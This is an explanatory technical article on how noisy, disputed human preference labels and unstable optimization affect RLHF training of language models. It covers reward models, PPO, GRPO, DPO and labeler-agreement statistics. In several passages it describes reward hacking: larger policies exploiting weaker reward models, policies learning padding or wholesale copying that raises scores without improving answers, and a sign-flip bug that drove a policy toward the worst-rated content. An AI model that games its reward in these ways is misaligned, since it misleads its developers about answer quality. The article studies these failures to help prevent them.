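# Noise and instability in training language models on human preference data

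## How training on human preferences works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People called labelers compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to check with a program, such as whether a summary covers the right points or whether a reply helps the person who asked.

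Human preference judgments are subjective, and some are wrong. Training on them can also fail for other reasons, and telling these problems apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

Before 2019, researchers who trained text generators by reinforcement learning mostly used automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a human-written reference. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had learned a reward from human comparisons in simulated environments, and Jaques and colleagues had used a penalty to keep a sequence model close to its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the two ideas to train a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. With only 5,000 human judgments, they trained it to write story continuations that labelers preferred to the original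 model's 88% of the time when the goal was a happy tone and 86% when it was vivid description. Its summaries were stranger, largely because of how the labelers worked. A year later, much the same group, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), developed the method into what most people now call RLHF in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

### From example answers to a trained policy

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a model that already predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and trains it further on example answers, so that its outputs are worth comparing. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. Imitation has limits, because the training loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym, and the model learns to imitate bad examples as well as good ones. In the same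 study, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

The developer next collects comparisons by sampling answers to a prompt and asking a labeler which is best. Ziegler and colleagues first tried marks out of ten, which in principle carry more information. But two good labelers would use the scale differently, and the marks drifted as the model's output changed. Labelers can choose between answers more consistently, although they still disagree a good deal.

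The third stage fits the reward model. This is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

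Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y^+$ is the answer the labeler chose and $y^-$ the other one. A gap of zero means even odds. A gap of 0.85 gives $1/(1+e^{-0.85})$, or a 70% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training minimizes the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward model scores one response 0.85 higher than another, the loss is 0.36 when the labeler prefers the higher-scored response and 1.21 when the labeler prefers the other. An unexpected choice therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, whether the labeler had a good reason for it or misread the question.

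The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the absolute level is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also assigns the same gap to a 70% preference whether three people in ten really do like the other answer better or nearly everyone agrees and many of the labels are mistakes.

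Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model under training now goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$, and a frozen copy from before this stage serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers to sampled prompts. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from the policy and averages $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, which gives a figure in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the penalty subtracts per nat. If an answer is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference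 model, its log-ratio is 1.39 nats, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers its reward by 0.14.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the answers, and it holds the policy in the region where the reward model's scores mean something. In their story task it also did part of the job itself, since labelers judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The objective has an exact solution, too:

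$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Dividing by a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies reward gaps, including wrong ones.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Nobody can compute that solution directly, because it involves a sum over every possible answer. Developers approach it with one of a few algorithms.

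Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored higher than expected. An extra network, the value model, estimates the expected score, and a clipping rule removes any gain from moving a token's probability outside a narrow band in one update. PPO was the default for years (*Relax*, 2026), but the value model uses a lot of memory and computation.

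Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and compares each answer with others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 become advantages of about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Since the value model is typically as large as the policy, removing it roughly halves the memory and computation for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

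Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It solves the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves a loss on the policy alone:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

DPO requires paired preferences and has no natural way to use a score from an automatic check, a limitation that *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

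### Where the method stands in 2026

Much of the reinforcement learning that laboratories now do uses no reward model. A program checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and that result is the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *G3PO* (2026) attributes the shift to policies gaming their reward models and to fields like mathematics, where correctness is unambiguous. RLHF is still needed for tasks that a program can't check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats RLHF as a statistical problem, calls the two methods complementary. The main difficulty in RLHF is that human judgments are noisy and varied, while in RLVR it is that correct answers may turn up too rarely to learn from.

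NVIDIA's model reports describe in some detail how the company combines RLHF with training on checkable tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran RLHF straight after supervised fine-tuning, then trained on checkable tasks in instruction following, mathematics and programming. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. Scores on mathematics and code rose after the RLHF stage even though its prompts contained neither, which they attribute to answers becoming less wordy and less repetitive.

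*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a different arrangement. The developers first trained the larger model, Super, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then trained several specialists from it, and finally trained a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities. One specialist, the "alignment teacher", learned primarily through RLHF, on a mix that included newly collected preference data. The single model was trained to match this teacher on 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

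DeepSeek has moved further from the classic method. For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the score-producing reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against written rubrics. DeepSeek reports that this needs only minimal human annotation. A model still has to judge the answers, however, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies the rubric.

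The KL penalty is also becoming less common. Nathan Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists recent recipes that omit it, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Wang and colleagues also omitted it, even for their RLHF stage. The objective above is still the right place to start, but a reader of a 2026 report should check whether the objective used there includes the KL penalty.

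### Four troubles that people run together

When a training run goes wrong, its developers may blame noisy labels, unstable training, reward hacking or a model that no longer writes properly. These faults have different remedies, and each can occur without the others.

Label noise is the part of the recorded judgments that does not reflect the quality the developer wants to teach, and it is in the data before training starts. It includes slips, guesses about unfamiliar subjects, and a habit of picking the longer answer. Random slips largely cancel out over many comparisons, but when many labelers share a habit, collecting more labels from the same people only teaches it to the model more firmly.

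Unstable optimization is a problem with how the policy is updated. Steps that are too large, poor estimates of the expected reward, or software bugs can make training go wrong even when every score is right. At worst the run ends in collapse, a sudden and lasting fall in answer quality. A milder sign is that runs differing only in their random seed give different results. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in 2019, when runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference model.

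In reward gaming, also called reward hacking, the policy's score rises but its answers don't improve. Training can look healthy while this happens because the curve developers monitor is the score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy.

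Language drift is a change in the model's writing, such as repetition, stock phrasing, or a switch into another language partway through a response. To discourage language switching, Wang and colleagues changed the reward when a purely English prompt got a response containing non-English tokens. They set that response's reward to the lowest in the batch minus 10.

Training can optimize a model for a bad goal and still leave its writing fluent, as an accident at OpenAI showed in 2019. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, which by itself would normally have produced gibberish. The error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training optimized for the worst-rated content while keeping the output in natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem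 when training had finished.

### How a few bad labels spread

Separate faults can still cause one another. For example, ten labelers might compare two answers to a question, one short and correct, the other padded. If all ten read carefully, seven would choose the short answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 in its favor. But if three of those seven are in a hurry and pick the longer text, the dataset records four votes for the short answer and six for the padded one. A reward model that fits those votes exactly has a gap of $\ln(4/6)$, or −0.41, so it scores the padded answer higher.

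Reinforcement learning can amplify this small difference in score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the padded answer $e^{0.41/0.1}$ times as often as the other, or about 58 times. Three hasty votes have made the policy almost certain to choose the padded answer over the other. This is reward gaming, because the score has risen while the answers have become worse. If the reward model has learned to favor length in general, padding spreads to other prompts and the prose drifts. Eventually the policy produces answers unlike any in the comparison data, where the scores are close to arbitrary, and updates based on those scores can make training collapse. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often led to instability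 or even collapse, which they attributed to misleading reward signals.

GRPO can turn noise into instability more directly. It divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so rewards of 0.010, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.002 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards a hundred times larger. When four answers are equally good and their scores differ only by error, the policy still gets a full-sized update.

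The summarization model trained by Ziegler and colleagues is a real case of the first two links, though less clear-cut than the example. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the labelers were not evaluating the quality the model was meant to learn. But copying did keep the summaries mostly accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 were accurate, compared with 8 from the supervised model. The instructions penalized inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so part of what looks like gaming was a sensible response to them.

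### Trouble with a perfect reward

Better labels would not prevent every failure. Ziegler and colleagues also ran an experiment without human judgments, in which they defined the true reward as the output of a sentiment classifier. There was therefore no label noise and no gap between the learned reward and the true one, but without the KL penalty the policy's writing still degenerated into strings such as "easily easily easily".

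Other failures come from the optimizer. Stiennon and colleagues gave PPO's value model its own parameters because updates to parameters it shared with the policy could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. Lambert describes TMax, a newer recipe for agents that work at a computer terminal, in which training was stable below five turns of interaction and became less stable past ten. The causes Lambert lists are very long interactions, answers begun under an older version of the policy, and small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that computes updates, all unrelated to how the work was scored.

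Training can be unstable even when a teacher model replaces the reward. When DeepSeek merged its specialist models, it compared full probability distributions. Estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens takes less computation, but the estimates varied so much that they often destabilized training. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments for Nemotron 3 Ultra, however, matching fuller distributions did consistently worse on some tasks, and NVIDIA suspected that sampled tokens gave a steadier signal.

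## Collecting comparisons from people who disagree

Two careful people who read the same pair of answers often choose different ones. A developer has to decide how to collect and combine their choices before training a reward model, and some of these decisions are hard to undo because many datasets record only which answer won, not the individual votes.

Early RLHF projects published how often their labelers agreed. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs, where chance agreement is 50%. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, extended the method to a much broader range of requests with about 40 contractors. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning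 from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected choices from crowdworkers who held open-ended conversations with a model.

| Project and task | Labelers with each other | Labelers with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: happiest of four story continuations | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues: best of four Reddit summaries | 46% | 38% | 61% |
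| Stiennon and colleagues: better of two Reddit summaries | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*: varied requests | 73% | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues: open-ended conversation | – | 63% | – |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labelers. The figures above follow its appendix, which breaks the estimates down.)

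Careless contractors can't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers who designed these tasks were trying to be consistent, and they still disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs and nearly four in ten of the four-way choices.

Labelers agree more often when the answers they compare differ more. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled from the same trained policy. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from the supervised model and the other from a person, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models this dependence with a formula in which the share of correct labels rises with the product of the labeler's squared ability and the variance in the answers' quality. Raising that product from 1 to 10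 lifts the share from 67.5% to 84.3%. A collector can therefore get cleaner labels by sampling answers that vary more in quality, as well as by hiring better labelers. However, reinforcement learning depends on telling apart answers from a single policy, which are harder to compare.

Some newer datasets report much higher agreement, but filtering can raise the figure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 over some 40,000 pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. The researchers calculated this after cleaning the data. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another, then dropped the pair if even those were far apart. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept every judgment and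 reports 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 0.27 for another dataset, MultiPref. The datasets differ, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but the 0.89 measures agreement only among the judgments that were kept.

Without such filtering, agreement had not improved by 2026. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five labelers agreed on only about a quarter of the items. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), agreement on judgments of stories was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 is also chance on this scale).

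### Error or difference of opinion

Many developers treat disagreement between labelers as error. On this view, one answer is better and each labeler judges imperfectly, so the remedy is to train labelers, check their work, and take a majority vote. Combining judgments does help. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, which had learned from many workers, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

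The other view is that people disagree because they want different things. A collector who believes this should keep every vote, record who cast it, and decide openly whose preferences the model will follow.

The most detailed evidence for real differences comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could prefer either answer, slightly or significantly, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers used the difference between the scores as the preference. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when labelers favored different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref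 pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some labelers significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and identified ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What the labelers disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of an ambiguous prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
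| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justified holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
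| Comply or refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal or refusal | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not labeler error. More than 75% involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. This is good evidence that taste matters a great deal, but the exact share is less certain. A labeler who skims two answers and picks the longer one produces a pair that looks just like a sincere disagreement about length. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

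Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores gave an average reward gap of 1.57 on pairs where the labelers agreed and 1.22 on diverging pairs. Where labelers had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, or 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. So reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward one side of a real dispute almost as hard as toward an answer that everyone likes.

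A small gap doesn't reliably mark a dispute either. When the researchers used gap size to identify strongly disputed pairs, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Training on every vote instead of the majority made little difference. Replacing people with a language model as judge also doesn't help, because the model picked a winner about as often in MultiPref's diverging pairs (73.8%) as in the agreed ones (73.1%).

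*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that one labeler preferred stories from reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them only 36.7% of the time overall. A separate regression for each labeler suggested that they noticed much the same features but weighed them differently, with some putting clarity first and others emotional immediacy. Averaging their preferences therefore doesn't describe any actual reader.

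Some labels may reflect the lack of a settled preference, rather than an error or an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people sometimes respond without having a preference, or form a weak one on the spot that depends on how the question is asked. A majority vote over such responses doesn't recover a real preference, and preserving them as minority opinions would also be a mistake. Stated preferences can also be short-lived. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who judged the same pairs again after three days favored the same answer only 68% of the time.

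Whether a dissenting vote is wrong also depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' own judgment from those who supply independent evidence and those who have their own authority to decide. OpenAI's early papers fit the first model. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened labelers partly on agreement with the researchers' own rankings. For that purpose, a labeler who disagrees with the researchers has made an error. A company that wants to know what its users like can't judge labelers by whether they agree with its researchers.

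### Averaging over groups that nobody recorded

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when the data omit something that affected the choices, such as the labeler's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They call this hidden context.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain ten. The average effect is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units per user, so the chatbot ought to show it. But only 20% of the comparisons favor the grant information, which gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39,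 under the Bradley–Terry model, so the policy learns to leave the information out. More labels from the same users would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not make it positive.

When there are more than two answers and every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted rewards rank the answers by what voting theory calls the Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. For example, if 51% of labelers prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C, then A wins 51% of its comparisons on average and B wins 74%. The reward model therefore puts B first, even though a majority prefers A to either alternative.

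Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the disagreement is independent from answer to answer and has the same distribution for each, the reward model still ranks answers by average benefit. Mistakes by tired labelers may come close to meeting these conditions, but disputes about refusals don't, because they affect some answers much more than others.

No algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Numerical scores can record this, and a regression on them converges to the average. But the average gives more weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Borda count can also reward dishonesty, since a labeler who wants A to win can vote for bad answers over B to lower B's count.

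The same problem arises when a developer mixes data labeled under different instructions. Anthropic's dataset combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. For a model trained on both sets, with no marker to separate them, the rate was 25%. The missing context in this case is the question the labeler was answering, which a developer can record with no extra effort.

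### Comparisons, scores and ties

Comparisons are still the better default. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which concerns search results, cites many earlier studies in which pairwise choices gave higher agreement than grades. Scores can also make careless work harder to catch. Ziegler and colleagues, who abandoned their 1-to-10 scale, warned that if many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a labeler could fool the quality filter with a simple strategy. But someone who suspects that a minority cares far more than the majority will also need some scores, at least on a sample.

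*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes the drawbacks of comparisons. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of answers, and choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. If labelers see several answers at once, their choice may depend on which other answers are shown. But showing more than two spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more answers, which is why the 2019 project used four. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends showing more answers when human labels are the bottleneck and fewer when labels are cheap, because the benefit of extra answers shrinks as data accumulate.

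Collectors differ on whether to allow ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered "about the same" as the middle of five options. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues offered six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, with no tie, though labelers could reject both answers as invalid. Averaging the votes still produced some ties, which they excluded from reward model training. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. Allowing ties seems safer, because a collector can drop them later but can't tell which forced choices were guesses.

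Ratings of preference strength are useful, but different workforces may use them differently. In HelpSteer3, labelers managed by Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those managed by another vendor, Translated, tended to choose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their labelers differently, although Translated's prompts may also have been easier. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding scales by showing a labeler two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. They tested the idea with existing scores and with a language model as the labeler, so nobody yet knows whether people would do it reliably.

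Another option is to ask labelers what other people would prefer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had three labelers estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, for 150 pairs. This lets labelers report disagreement even when they have a clear favorite themselves. A widely used reward model's scores correlated with these estimates much more strongly when a prompt had one correct answer (0.80) than when it had several (0.57). Part of that difference came from the mix of datasets, but a gap remained on data like the model's training data (0.84 against 0.69).

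### How many labelers, and which ones

A budget of 30,000 labels can cover 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per pair, to cover as many comparisons as possible, and gave each labeler some questions from a shared pool, about 10–20% of the total, to measure agreement. Collecting mostly single labels works well if most disagreement is random. Learning which pairs divide people requires several labels on each pair.

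In that case, the individual votes are worth keeping. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups, and adds that even a method designed for diversity loses information if it ends by selecting one answer where several were acceptable. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues could do their study because the datasets' creators still had the individual labels.

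*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is one of the few papers to report the cost and speed of labeling. Fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At those rates, 30,000 labels would take about 12 weeks and cost $3,000 to $21,000. In the same project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 carefully curated pairs were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

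A small team of annotators is easier to train, but the model learns the team's habits. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data for Bai and colleagues, who decided which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote rather than how they voted. HelpSteer3 drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers asking a chatbot's own users to compare responses, as ChatGPT does when it displays two answers side by side. This produces a very large volume of data from the people the product is for, but with no quality control, so the method has to estimate each user's attentiveness from the votes themselves.

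### Criteria, order and training

Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of rules. They asked for honesty but didn't expect fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers a list of criteria, starting with capturing the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy, and ending with matching the post's style. They told labelers to give more weight to the items near the top, but said there were no hard rules for trade-offs and that people would learn to make them through practice and feedback.

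The table of causes above suggests that written instructions for annotators should first cover answer length, formatting, and how to handle ambiguous prompts. A rule such as "prefer the shorter answer if both are complete" would settle many disputes, but it would do so according to the rule writer's preferences. Agreement could therefore rise without the labels coming any closer to what users want.

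Labelers may also need to know what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it learns to drive only fairly well. In the paper's human study, people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences, and priming changed those beliefs. The theory concerns agents that take actions, so it is uncertain how far it applies to written answers.

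Some people favor whichever answer comes first, so collectors should randomize positions and then check for a remaining lean. In HelpSteer3 the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, which indicates almost no lean toward either position. Reading order matters too, because a vague summary looks clear to a reader who already knows the story. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had labelers write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post.

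The researchers trained labelers by paying them to work through a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, labelers were immediately told which option the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who were fast enough and agreed often enough, then stayed in touch through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls.

Larger operations rely more on hidden test questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents a labeler's commitment as a number $\theta$ that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The labeler follows the formula at $\theta = 1$ and chooses at random at $\theta = 0$. If a pair has a reward gap of 2.2, a labeler gets it right 90% of the time at $\theta = 1$ and 75% of the time at $\theta = 0.5$. Test questions with clear answers can expose this carelessness. Questions about taste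 would penalize people for being in the minority, and no test question can reveal a habit that labelers share with the people who wrote it.

### Continuous or batched collection

As the policy trains, it starts to produce text unlike anything in the original comparisons, so the collector needs fresh labels. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had labelers judge samples from the current policy throughout the training of their summarization models. They retrained the reward model 19 times and paused training whenever the labels fell behind. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with the same number of labels, all for samples from the original model, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. For story continuations, collecting labels throughout training made no difference.

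The system was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, and the team often had to switch temporarily to fixed data to debug a job. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the system identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model.

The summarizers that copied whole sentences were trained in this setting. The labelers' taste for copying didn't depend on the trained model. The researchers used the first three sentences of each text as a baseline summary, and labelers preferred it to the human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. They even slightly preferred it to the trained model's summaries. That model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Another policy, which started from supervised training on human summaries, did so only 6% and 30% of the time, and labelers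 preferred the copying model to it by 80% to 20% and 74% to 26%.

For news, the instructions even required labelers to reject quotations that weren't verbatim, so they could use the shortcut of checking for copied sentences without breaking any rule. The agreement rates fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%), as expected if they shared a shortcut. On the story task, they agreed more often with the researchers than with each other. The researchers had checked only 100 items per task, so the difference may be due to chance, but it illustrates why agreement among labelers is a poor measure of quality by itself.

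Ziegler and colleagues drew two lessons. The first was to ask less ambiguous questions, such as what is wrong with a summary or how to correct it, because people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each of them has found one. The second was to work in batches. They suggested collecting labels, training the reward model, and freezing it while the policy trains, then collecting more labels on the new policy's outputs. This leaves time to check each batch before training on it.

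Stiennon and colleagues did this a year later, and their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of the pairs used for the main check. They also started training labelers much more closely at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to batches alone. To detect gradual changes in the labelers' standards, they included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and found that how often each side won stayed roughly constant.

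About once a week for five weeks, Bai and colleagues replaced the models that workers talked to. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models clearly higher. Bai and colleagues note that the pool of workers also changed during the project, which may make it harder to judge how much the weekly updates contributed.

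## Measuring the noise in a preference dataset

Agreement between labelers is the easiest measure of noise to collect, but it is easy to misread. Estimating an error rate from it requires an assumption about how people err, and the estimate depends a good deal on that assumption. If two labelers choose the same answer 73% of the time, that doesn't mean 27% of the labels are wrong, or that no reward model can predict more than 73% of them.

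### Agreement and kappa

Agreement rates rise when there are fewer options or when one option is much more popular, so many papers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate the two labelers would reach if each kept their usual mix of choices but assigned them at random. When the two answers appear in random order, each labeler should pick the first about half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5. An agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of $0.23/0.5$, or 0.46. In this balanced case, kappa is always twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information to the agreement rate.

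Kappa adds information beyond the raw agreement rate when one option dominates, though the result can look odd. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero because two people accepting pairs at those rates would agree that often by chance. Both figures are correct. The annotators agreed about the ordinary pairs, but their answers don't show whether they would recognize a bad one. The same thing can happen when labelers mark answers as safe or unsafe and nearly all of them are safe.

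Measured agreement also depends on how ties are handled. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Stiennon and colleagues excluded every comparison on which either person was indifferent, so their 73% agreement isn't comparable with a figure that counts ties.

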